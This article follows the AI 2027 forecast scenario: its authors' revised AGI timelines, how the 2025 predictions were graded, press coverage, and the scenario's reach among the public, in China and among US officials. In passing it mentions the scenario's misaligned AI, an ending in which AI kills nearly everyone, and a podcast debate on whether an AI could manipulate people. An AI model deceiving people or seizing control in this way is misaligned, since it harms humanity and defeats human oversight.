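Oliver Habryka, who helped build the website, argued that people who believe AGI is close should say so loudly, partly so that everyone can see if they turn out to be wrong. Another commenter thought the title hardly mattered, because nobody will hold it against the authors if AI is plainly transforming the world by the end of 2027, and if it isn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have spared them criticism. But a later year would at least have matched what most of the authors believed. People remember a title much better than a footnote about medians, and few will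 guess that the year in this one is a mode rather than a median.

The group tried to fix this on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, by adding a note to the website's opening text. In it, Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they don't know exactly when AGI will be built and that their median forecasts were "somewhat longer" than 2027.

### Later, then earlier

The group's median forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The table gives each forecaster's median dates. For forecasts made since late 2025, the first milestone is the automated coder, which is slightly easier to reach than the one used before. It is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. AGI here means an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental work, which the group calls top-expert-dominating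 AI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI: 2028 | Superhuman coder: 2030. AGI: 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | AGI: end of 2029 | AGI: 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI: 2030 | AGI: 2035 |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Automated coder: late 2029. AGI: December 2030 | Automated coder: early 2032. AGI: January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid-2028. AGI: about mid-2029 | Automated coder: mid-2030. AGI: about mid-2033 |
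| August 2026 | Little change, slightly earlier | Little change, slightly earlier |
| September 2026 | Automation of the whole AI research process: end of 2028 | No new figure |
| Later in autumn 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher: 2027 |

In July 2025, Lifland pushed his forecast later because of corrections to the timelines model and a METR trial in which experienced programmers took longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools. Kokotajlo did the same in August after talking with Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecast he mostly agreed with. Both then moved their forecasts later again because of the new model. Lifland put the automated coder a year and a half later than the model's estimate, and AGI a year and a half earlier, because the model leaves out AI's help with designing chips and automating the wider economy.

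In April 2026 the group's forecasts reversed direction and moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the shift mainly to coding agents improving faster than the group had expected. METR had revised its tests, and new systems, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had kept to the faster trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, so this adjustment could account for roughly a third of the change in his date.

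The August update changed the evidence more than the dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead give most weight to uplift, which here means how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that programmers already worked twice as fast with AI, that the speed-up minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The speed-up minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder around May 2028. With the 3.5-month doubling time that the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would have been late 2027.

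Kokotajlo was struck that separate calculations from uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave about the same date. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the group admits that its members might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing their numbers, though Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he chose his.

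The group also changed what its dates mean. Until August, it was unclear whether the forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and the forecasters had made different assumptions about this. They now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This sensibly separates technology from politics, but it makes the forecasts harder to score, because the group could attribute any delay to a deliberate slowdown.

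In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a subcommittee that AI companies had about a 50% chance of automating the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. That is harder than automating coding alone. He gave similar odds for superintelligence by 2029 in an interview summarised in October by the Turkish newspaper Sözcü in *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*.

This forecast lasted only weeks. METR had examined Anthropic's work from inside the company and estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice the historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. As Zvi recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI Futures Project concluded that, if METR was right, AI's speedup of research was about five months ahead of AI 2027's schedule. All the group's forecasters now expected a superhuman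 AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030. Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion would be "happening in 2027 after all".

Zvi agreed with the direction of this change but thought the group had gone a little too far. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. He also complained that forecasters should have accepted the evidence months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own pace all along. This criticism is fair, because Lifland had AGI in 2035 as recently as January 2026, and a forecaster who had weighed the companies' claims properly shouldn't have moved so far because of one report. The size of the swing also suggests that the earlier dates rested on less evidence than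 their precision implied. Still, the group published every revision, and its dates have moved both earlier and later, which is a better sign than always moving in the same direction.

### How the press reported the delay

The press covered the December 2025 revision widely, mostly as a retreat. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Under a nearly identical headline, the *Irish Examiner* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", and superintelligence in 2034. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the group as "backpedaling" from a prediction that autonomous coding would probably arrive by 2027.

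In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a correction, complaining that the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied that the group was confident of 2027. It also said that the *Guardian*, the *Daily Mirror*, the *Independent* and the *Washington Post* had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the new model's output when every input is set to its median. Those four newspapers had presented that output as Kokotajlo's view, although the model's website showed Lifland's inputs by default, and Lifland's dates were several years later than Kokotajlo's.

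The comparison made the change look about twice as large as it was. The articles had superintelligence moving seven years, from 2027 to 2034. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. The reporters were right that the forecasts had moved later, though, and the group concedes that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, which made the mistake easy to make. It has since changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs first. The foreword on the AI 2027 site already included the note about modes and medians when these articles appeared, but that correction was evidently not enough to offset the impression the title gave.

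### Grading the predictions for 2025

AI 2027 contains many specific numbers, and in February 2026 two of its authors checked the ones that had come due. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives each prediction a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

Company valuations show how this works. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, between two and three months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months. Dividing the scenario's time by the actual time gives a pace of roughly 0.4. Lifland put the group's own figure at 44% in the comments on Steve Newman's blog, Second Thoughts.

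Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives a pace of 75%, and their median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead averaged within each category and then across categories, so that computing power counted only once. This gave between 58% and 66%, which they reported as roughly 65%. They preferred this method because they are fairly sure how much computing power companies will have and much less sure what it will make possible. The choice also made their scenario look less accurate, which is some evidence that they weren't trying to make themselves look good.

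| Measure | In AI 2027 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% | Surprisingly slow |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Two different curves | 1.04 times the pace of one, 0.66 times the pace of the other | On pace or behind, depending on the curve |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
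| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Well behind |
| AI's speed-up of software research | Higher than the group now estimates | About where the group had thought it stood in early 2025 | Behind |
| Computing power | Rapid growth, with larger training runs | Mostly as predicted, but probably no training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's | Mostly on pace |

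The result for time horizons is less informative than it looks. The 1.04 compares reality with a typical path from the April 2025 model, and the 0.66 compares it with the mistaken curve on the group's published graph. The old and new models also give different forecasts for the end of 2026. On a path that matches the story's speed, the old model predicts that AI will manage three-week tasks by then, and the new one predicts year-long tasks, which are about 17 times longer in working hours. The same measurement could therefore be well ahead of one path and far behind the other.

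Lifland and Kokotajlo found that most of the story's descriptions had held up too. AI agents appeared in mid-2025, with demonstrations much like those in the story, and people were slow to adopt them. They admit that some descriptions were easy to get right, such as the account of how companies train a model to follow written rules, which was already true at publication. AI 2027 had also predicted no more incidents as extreme as the chatbot Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", which Lifland and Kokotajlo list as a possible counterexample because users had prompted only part of its behaviour. The clearest miss was OpenBrain's long lead over its American rivals. They now put the real leader's advantage at two months at most.

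To turn the 65% into dates, they assumed the rest of the scenario would also unfold at 65% of its original pace. The scenario's takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. Dividing 21 by 0.65 gives 32 months, so the takeoff would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. They then moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

This assumes that the story describes one process that can run faster or slower. A reader of Newman's blog objected that it describes two, because life goes on roughly as normal until early 2027 and then AI suddenly takes over most office work. The objection is reasonable, and it also limits what the good record of Kokotajlo's 2021 post can show. The grading can support the group's dates only for someone who already accepts the mechanism.

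By July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo had added a note that newer data put the pace at about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%. Part of the rise was real, because revenues and valuations had caught up with the scenario. Part may have come from a change in which predictions were counted. In August the group dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the poor result on SWE-bench Verified, and those for computing power in late 2025. Replacing expired predictions with current ones is reasonable, but the later figures aren't directly comparable with the original 65%.

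The August grading also brought new misses. The largest was public concern about AI, which hadn't risen at all in the survey the group had chosen. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead think AI is plainly more prominent than a year earlier and wonder whether they picked the wrong survey. The Chinese government also hadn't merged the country's AI projects, which it does in mid-2026 in the scenario. But the best Chinese models were around four months behind the best American ones by one measure, while the scenario has DeepCent's about six months behind.

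### Have outsiders checked?

The authors chose the measures, estimated the values that nobody can observe and decided how to average them, so outside checks would be very useful. They published a spreadsheet with every prediction and its result. Several people have checked parts of the scenario, but nobody outside the group appears to have regraded all of it.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a reader's review, judged the forecast more favorably than its authors did. It put the best SWE-bench Verified score at 82% in September 2025, against the predicted 85%, and called the prediction remarkably close. The authors counted only 74.5%, by mid-2025. The scores differ partly because of the later date, and probably also because the higher one came from letting the model make several attempts and pick the best. Even by the higher figure, scores had risen 10 points instead of the predicted 13.

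Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks back at a survey by AI Digest, a project that Lifland co-founded, in which people predicted AI's progress during 2025. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the real figure was 81%. Their forecast of the AI companies' combined revenue was only about half the real figure. Like AI 2027, they were too optimistic about this benchmark and too cautious about revenue, so its errors for 2025 were fairly ordinary, at least among the sort of forecasters who take such surveys.

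Newman made the most serious challenge. He argued that the 65% reflected measures such as benchmark scores and datacentres, while the whole plot depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and on that measure the group had scored itself at only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that when they wrote AI 2027 they had overestimated how much AI was already helping, because METR's trial of AI coding tools hadn't come out yet. They had then measured progress from that inflated starting point. Kokotajlo said the speed-up had grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower level. Newman corrected his post.

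Their explanation is convincing about the rate of growth, but the lower level still matters, because less help from AI means slower research. By autumn, the measure on which the scenario had done worst in February was ahead of schedule, according to METR's estimate for Anthropic. Nobody can observe this measure directly. The estimates depend on staff surveys, a few experiments and expert judgement, so the change probably reflects better information as well as faster progress.

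### Bets and bounties

The group also gave critics a financial reason to find its mistakes. On its About page, the AI Futures Project offers these payments:

- $100 for finding an error in its work
- at least $250 for changing the team's mind on a forecast so important that they would have written the scenario substantially differently
- $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario

It also invites anyone who disagrees with a forecast to bet against it. The bounties have had more visible results so far, with awards to titotal and Johnson for finding faults in the timelines model. But the group judges the claims itself, and $250 is a small prize for overturning the central forecast.

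In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues announced two bets. In one, Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI won't reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Guillermo Rauch, a software executive, will judge it. Taking the group's side makes sense only for someone who thinks AI will more likely than not reach the milestone by then. That roughly matched Kokotajlo's forecast at the time but not Lifland's, which had a median of 2030.

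Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 won't be as accurate as Kokotajlo's 2021 post. The question is to be settled as of April 2028 by some members of a panel consisting of the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, Zvi, Daniel Eth and the top three AI systems of the day. Kulveit pays $800 if he loses and collects $100 if he wins, so the bet favors the group if the scenario has more than a one-in-nine chance of matching the earlier post. Kokotajlo evidently thought the chance was higher than that, but the team member who wrote the announcement joked that the odds were "criminal" and that the group was giving its money away.

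The bets are too small to deter anyone from publishing a careless forecast, but they are useful because they make both sides agree in advance on a date, a judge and a definition. The group had trouble finding varied bets because most offers came down to whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. It asked instead for bets on what would happen if there were one, since those would test parts of the scenario that bets on timing can't.

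## How the scenario reached a mass audience

The AI Futures Project arranged a good deal of publicity before AI 2027 came out. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, visited the group's Berkeley office the week before and published his column at launch. On the same day, Scott Alexander announced the scenario on his blog, and Dwarkesh Patel released a three-hour interview with Alexander and Kokotajlo.

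Roose had the most general readership of the three, and his column also ran abroad, for example in Malaysia's The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He opened with Chinese spies and frightened engineers, and described the scenario as "rigorously researched science fiction". He worried that a dramatised forecast can slide into apocalyptic fantasy and tends to miss boring outcomes, such as AI that mostly behaves well, but he still thought the exercise was worth doing. He also quoted Kokotajlo as predicting AI agents better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". Unlike Alexander, he did not explain that the team's medians were later.

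Alexander brought an audience that already trusted him. His post on Astral Codex Ten began by saying that Kokotajlo had got everything right in his 2021 predictions, a claim Alexander took back a line later. Alexander rarely gives podcast interviews. He hoped his celebrity would get people to listen to Kokotajlo, and compared himself to a Hollywood actor sitting beside an expert on famine.

Patel says he came in sceptical and learned a tremendous amount by trying out his objections on two of the scenario's authors. He asked about bottlenecks often enough that Alexander suggested listeners take a sip of their drink each time. The interview was a long public argument in which the authors had to answer questions, which a column or a blog post couldn't provide.

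Within a few weeks, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched the interview. A later, undated copy of the interview's YouTube listing on Glasp, a video-summary site, shows about 333,000 views. If both figures are right, about half of those views came in the first few weeks.

The group's page on the funding site Manifund, *AI Futures Project*, specifies that the million were unique visitors. That is a count of people, or at least devices, but it doesn't show how much of the 71-page document they read. In April 2025 the host of AI Explained gave a looser figure in *AI CEO*, telling his viewers that the scenario had "millions and millions of views online". He gave no source and may have been counting social media posts about it.

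### Podcasts and interviews

Kokotajlo then appeared on Hard Fork, the *New York Times* technology podcast that Roose co-hosts, on the podcast of the conservative talk-radio host Glenn Beck, and on Win-Win, which the former poker professional Liv Boeree presents. Team members gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and Kokotajlo's former employer, OpenAI.

Nate Silver, the election forecaster, and Maria Konnikova, a writer and professional poker player, discussed the scenario on their podcast without the AI 2027 team. They argued about whether an AI could manipulate people as well as it does in the story. Silver said that good poker players learn not to let opponents manipulate them. Konnikova replied that this is easy in poker because everyone at the table knows the others are out to beat them, whereas in ordinary life people have to stay open to real alliances and so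 are easier to fool. Silver thought that manipulative people are often obvious in ordinary life too, and gave Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, as an example. The AI 2027 team noted that Newsom was a leading contender for the next Democratic presidential nomination, so not everyone found him obviously manipulative. The debate was more entertaining than important, since the plot doesn't depend on superhuman persuasion.

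In May 2025 Kokotajlo gave a long interview, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), to Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the *New York Times*. Douthat says he had about two hours of dark thoughts after reading the scenario, then went back to worrying about tariffs and the next pope. He introduced Kokotajlo as a herald of the apocalypse, and Kokotajlo spent part of the conversation playing that down, saying that the future was very hard to predict, that the scenario was a best guess and not a recommendation, and that his own guess was now closer to 2028.

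The interview put the argument in terms that listeners with no interest in AI research could follow. Douthat accepted that a superintelligence might quickly work out how to build a robot plumber. But he would bet on five to ten years before robot plumbers were common, because factories need land and supply chains, which people would still control. Kokotajlo guessed it would go substantially faster, because a president afraid of China would set up special zones with no red tape. They disagreed about politics as much as technology. The US vice-president later appeared on the same programme and told Douthat that he had read the scenario.

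### The video that outgrew the website

The scenario reached its largest audience through a YouTube video rather than the website. *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025), released on 9 July 2025, retells the scenario in about 35 minutes. Its presenter, Aric Floyd, is a former actor who hosts AI in Context, a channel that the nonprofit 80,000 Hours had just started. 80,000 Hours announced the video in a newsletter, *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025), and wrote that it was time for the broader public to join the conversation about fast AI progress.

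Floyd begins with the authors' credentials. He says Kokotajlo is known for being "very early and very right", then plays the vice-president's remark and introduces Yoshua Bengio as the world's most cited computer scientist. He stacks blocks on a table to show how much computing power each generation of models has used. When the story reaches the committee's vote on Agent-4, he asks viewers to pause and decide how they would vote. He also says that the scenario "predicts the extinction of the human race" unless people make different choices, which emphasizes one of its two endings over the other.

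The video's makers had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. In December 2025 they published detailed figures for that video and for their second one, about the day xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The second video came out about three months after the first.

| | AI 2027 video | Grok video |
|---|---|---|
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
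| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| Traffic from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | about $0.40 |

In *New Video*, Messinger and Floyd (2026) reported that the AI 2027 video had recently passed 10 million views as of March 2026. That is at least ten times the number of people who visited the scenario's website in its first weeks, although one person can view the video several times.

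The average view lasted about ten minutes, and the story splits into its two endings well after that point. Some people leave in the first minute and others stay to the end. Still, in many of the 10 million views, people must have seen how fast events move but not the choice that the plot leads up to.

The estimated cost depends on the value placed on staff time. The makers spent about $50,000 directly and some 450 hours of work. A few months earlier, Abramovitch (2025) had put the total at $126,000 in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, which tries to rate AI safety communication the way GiveWell rates health charities. The two accounts give nearly the same direct costs, so their totals differ because Abramovitch prices an hour of staff time at about $170 and the other account at about $240.

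The AI 2027 video was cheap for the amount of viewing it produced. It cost $160,000 and was watched for 1.4 million hours, or about 525 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch estimates that YouTube advertising buys about eight minutes per dollar. He then adjusts for how influential the viewers are, how well the message comes across and how much he agrees with it, which is much more subjective. One creator whom he had ranked low complained of large errors in the data and recalculated his own score as 389 instead of 18. The figures for the AI 2027 video are more reliable because Floyd supplied them himself.

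The video makers say they have no good data on who watched or whether it changed anyone's behaviour. They guess that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. By that guess, 1.4 million hours of viewing equal about 4,700 to 470,000 hours of reading, a range too wide to support much of a conclusion about impact.

On YouTube, 97% of the video's ratings were positive. Complaints in the comments were mostly about alarmism, speculation and the way the story sets the United States against China. A more careful critic wrote that the video left out the most important caveat, that the forecast depends heavily on its authors' own judgement. The same critic thought it implied that most experts agreed with the scenario's core assumptions, and cited a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence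 in which 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. 80,000 Hours says the video does cover some criticisms and counterarguments, though viewers may be more likely to remember the credentials given in its opening. Messinger and Floyd felt afterwards that they had not stated their central message directly enough, and made another video to set out the whole argument.

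### Broadcasters and second-hand versions

Other channels made their own versions, including a 37-minute video by Species | Documenting AGI. By then, a video could substitute for the report. For example, the forum post *AI 2027: Fact or Fiction?*, which invited people to discuss the scenario, told them to read the report or watch one of the videos.

The BBC covered the scenario in August 2025. BBC World Service's *AI2027* (2025) is an eight-minute film that uses commercial AI video tools to act out scenes from the story. It also includes Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's authors, and Gary Marcus, a sceptic who had reviewed a draft. BBC News' *AI and the Future of Humanity* (2025), a 24-minute episode of the technology programme Tech Now, aired the next day. The BBC also published the story in Nigerian Pidgin as *Na so AI fit take destroy human beings for 2027?*.

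The scenario lost detail with each retelling. In its race ending, AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, and in the other ending most people live. The BBC World Service described the scenario as a research paper predicting that AI will go rogue in 2027 and lead to extinction "within a decade". The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, then retold the BBC's film in *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?*, which gives the prediction as AI "will destroy all of humaity by 2037". Its writer presumably got that year by adding ten to 2027. The date is seven years later than the one in the scenario, and the article omits the ending in which most people live.

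Kokotajlo's personal estimate changed in a similar way. Roose reported that Kokotajlo saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. The blurb for The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026), a two-hour interview from July, gives it as a 70% chance of human extinction, which leaves out catastrophes that humanity survives. Most people who have heard the number have probably heard the extinction version.

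### The Chinese-language coverage

The best evidence on foreign coverage is a study of how Chinese platforms discussed AI 2027 in the first days after its release. The researchers searched news sites, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs by hand, then used an AI research tool to look for anything they had missed. They analysed one news article, one forum thread, two videos and five blog posts, nearly all from 4 to 7 April 2025. Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, commented on the study before publication.

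Coverage began within a day. A news article appeared on the messaging app WeChat, then on Sina Finance and The Paper, two large news platforms, under a headline about superintelligence taking over the world and people becoming background characters in a video game. It quoted Farhadi and Roose and gave Kokotajlo's 70% figure, all of which are in Roose's *New York Times* column, so its writer probably used the column as well as the scenario. Several items described the 71-page document as having 76 pages, which suggests that their writers copied from one another.

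Most audiences were small. One video had 105 views and another 844, and a blog post had 24 after two weeks. The only full translation the researchers found, made by Google's Gemini, had 105 views. The exception was a thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, which had 155,480 views. Its contributors argued about how soon AGI would come and how hard alignment is, and many thought the scenario was biased against China. Some suspected that it was meant to influence American policy.

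The researchers were most interested in what the Chinese versions left out. The news article gave a timeline with every reference to China removed, including DeepCent and the theft of Agent-2. Other posts did the same or softened these parts. One of the videos, a subtitled excerpt from Patel's interview, stopped before the sections on the race with China and on misalignment. The fullest accounts appeared in less regulated places. One blogger covered the theft, Taiwan and both endings under the title "A Science Fiction Article".

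The scenario's website was still accessible in China without special software, even though one ending has the Chinese government fall. The researchers' explanation is that official censors concentrate on material that could mobilise large numbers of people, and hardly anyone was reading this. They think the writers probably censored themselves. They also propose watching for changes, because they would expect Beijing to block foreign forecasts more consistently, allow less variety in domestic discussion and issue an official line on China's AI abilities if it came to treat AGI as an urgent security matter. AGI may not yet be a priority for Beijing if material like AI 2027 keeps circulating freely.

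The pattern of omissions is real, and in the news article it is hard to explain by chance, but its interpretation is much less certain. Nine items from four days is a small sample, and there is no comparison group of short summaries in other languages, which may also leave out the geopolitics. The video excerpt covers only the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview, so its maker may simply have stopped there. If small audiences explain why the censors left the website alone, its continued availability is weak evidence of Beijing's priorities. The researchers warn against overinterpreting a single case and say they couldn't tell whether authors, editors or officials made the cuts.

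### Why it spread so far

Many people have tried to explain the scenario's success, but hardly anyone has tested an explanation. The closest thing to a test is a comparison of two AI in Context videos. They had the same presenter and similar budgets, but the one about AI 2027 got more than three times as many views. Its three extra months online and the novelty of a new channel explain some of the difference, but production quality can't. The subject probably explains much of it.

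The makers think people keep watching because the video tells a story. This is probably right, although the Grok video also told a story and held its viewers for a larger share of its length. The makers also note that people shared this video more than the Grok one, in group chats and on social media. However, only 4% of the traffic came from outside YouTube. That figure may miss some links sent in private chats, but most viewers must have found the video on YouTube itself, where the makers kept testing new titles and thumbnails, which they call crucial. Their newsletter, which goes to 500,000 people, helped at the start but could have supplied only a small part of the total.

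The channel's creators chose AI 2027 for their first video because they thought a story would appeal to people who had no reason to trust them yet. A reader objected that specific predictions should need more trust than an abstract argument with its assumptions laid out. Both may be right, because a story can hold people's attention before they trust its source, but they should trust the source a good deal more before believing the story.

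Nearly everyone who introduces Kokotajlo mentions how he left OpenAI. Patel says he risked millions in equity, 80,000 Hours says he gave up millions, and The Diary Of A CEO says he "walked away from $2 million". Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who made a token donation to the group, describes him more cautiously as a whistleblower who "tried to walk away" from large amounts of money. Nanda had not expected the public to receive the scenario so well, and he listed Kokotajlo's reputation among the reasons the group might keep getting attention. The story makes a good introduction because it counters the suspicion that someone predicting doom is doing it for money. Any estimate of how many people it persuaded to read the scenario would be a guess.

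Alexander's fame as a blogger, the year in the title and the endorsements also seem to have helped the scenario spread. Austin Chen, who approved the group's page on Manifund, found an early version rather unimpressive and thought too many people were working on the writing and design. He was much happier with the finished version and credited the group's choice of partners: Alexander for the writing, Lightcone's Oliver Habryka for the website and Patel for the podcast. Editors at outlets from the *New York Times* to the BBC found the year useful enough to put in headlines. A video with 10 million views opened with a list of credentials that included Bengio's cautious recommendation.

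The research behind the scenario seems to have mattered less to ordinary readers. Soon after the launch, Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that many people had missed the five supplements, which in his view turned a "cool story" into a serious contribution. The supplements may have helped indirectly, by persuading journalists and experts to take the story seriously.

The scenario also reached more people because they could enjoy it without believing it. Inference's *Review: AI 2027* recommends reading it both as a forecast and as speculative fiction that grew out of the culture of the AI companies. Alexander names two earlier concrete stories about AGI, by L Rudolf L and Josh C, and thinks AI 2027 improved on them mainly in its detail and its sources.

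AI 2027's obvious rival for influence is "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher. Like AI 2027, it forecast AGI around 2027 and warned of a race with China, but it made its case without characters or a plot. Roose classed it as a manifesto and described it as widely read in policy circles. There seem to be no published audience figures for it, so it's unclear how many more people AI 2027 reached, or whether AI 2027 reached more policymakers.

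## How the scenario reached US officials and what they took from it

J.D. Vance, the US vice-president, seems to be the only senior official who has said in public that he read AI 2027. In May 2025, he told Ross Douthat on the *New York Times* podcast where Kokotajlo had recently been a guest that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on" but hadn't listened to the episode. Vance didn't mention the title, and Douthat replied that the paper would have given him the gist.

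Douthat then asked whether the US government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, though not as badly as in the *Terminator* films. He added that the arms race Vance had been describing made this harder. Vance said he didn't know. He asked whether China would pause too, and worried that if it didn't, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China.

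Vance's words are strong evidence that he read at least part of the scenario. He had no obvious reason to invent having read it, and Kokotajlo fits the description he gave. But his words don't show whether he read all 71 pages, or the footnotes where the authors put many of their doubts. The Irish Examiner said only that he "appeared to reference" AI 2027, but others have reported the remark less carefully. Axios' *First look* (2026) states as fact that he read it. Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* says that Vance mentioned it by name, which he didn't. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode for 80,000 Hours, list him among "millions" of readers.

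### Other contacts in Washington

Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, also reacted publicly to the scenario, but only to complain when Kokotajlo moved his forecast to a later date. Marcus writes that Krishnan was angry at having been misled. The anger may be partly Marcus's interpretation, since he had criticised the scenario from the start and welcomed another critic. Still, the scenario was evidently familiar enough in the White House for a change in its dates to matter. Krishnan's complaint was weaker by autumn 2026, when the group's forecasts had shifted closer to 2027 again.

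There is less evidence of contact with Congress. AI Futures Project lists congressional staffers among the past players of its tabletop exercise, along with journalists and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It doesn't say how many staffers played, when, or for whom they worked, so they could have been two junior aides or the senior staff of a committee that writes AI law. The claim is plausible, and staffers may have preferred not to be named, but nobody outside the group seems to have confirmed it.

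The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a comparable but much better documented exercise in July 2026. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) names one attendee, Shri Thanedar, a Democratic congressman from Michigan, and includes a staff photograph of him. Members and staffers from the House's homeland security and China committees had to respond to a simulated crisis over Taiwan in which China used AI to help attack American infrastructure. A similar report on one of the AI 2027 exercises would establish who took part and what they practised.

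The AI 2027 team also spoke to people who work on policy, at the Federation of American Scientists and on the podcast of Lawfare, which covers law and national security. These events gave people in policy circles a chance to hear the argument, but they are not evidence that any official acted on it.

No member of Congress seems to have cited AI 2027 by name in public, even when discussing closely related subjects. In June 2025, about a month after the Vance interview, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. Its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, warned about AI that breaks loose from human control, using a clip from *The Matrix* and a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI. He said that companies shouldn't release American or Chinese AGI until people know it is safe, and that he was working on a bill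 to require this (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, hearing transcript, 2025).

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, came closer to the scenario's plot when he asked about the strategic surprise that automating AI research might bring. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the hearing, praises the question but finds the members still far too preoccupied with beating China. Moran could have got the idea from AI 2027, but he could also have got it from an AI company or from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays of the year before.

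Three months later the House Oversight Committee held its own hearing on the future of AI. Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China’s threats toward Taiwan* (2025) says that ten years earlier nobody in Washington would have taken seriously the idea that AI could pass human intelligence by 2029, and that the hearing showed how much this had changed. AI 2027 may have contributed to the change, but so did the AI companies, which had been making similar predictions for years.

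### A case for racing China?

A critic who writes as SE Gyges argues that AI 2027 backfired because readers, whatever the intent, took it as a recommendation and as a warning about competition with China, not about unsafe development. Gyges blames the spies, cyberattacks and troop movements, which make the story exciting but distract from the safety argument, and suspects that Alexander's rewriting made this worse. Gyges also points out that the Chinese AI in the story is always misaligned and only the American one might be aligned, so keeping AI safe and keeping America ahead become the same goal. The main evidence is that Vance read the scenario and still answered a question about pausing with a worry about China.

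Another commenter thought this was unfair to Vance. Washington had been preoccupied with China for more than a decade, so this reader considered it an excellent result for a single piece of writing that the vice-president didn't dismiss a pause out of hand. The second commenter's reading fits the transcript better, because "I don't know" leaves a pause open. But Douthat had raised the idea of pausing, so Vance's willingness to consider it was partly due to good interviewing.

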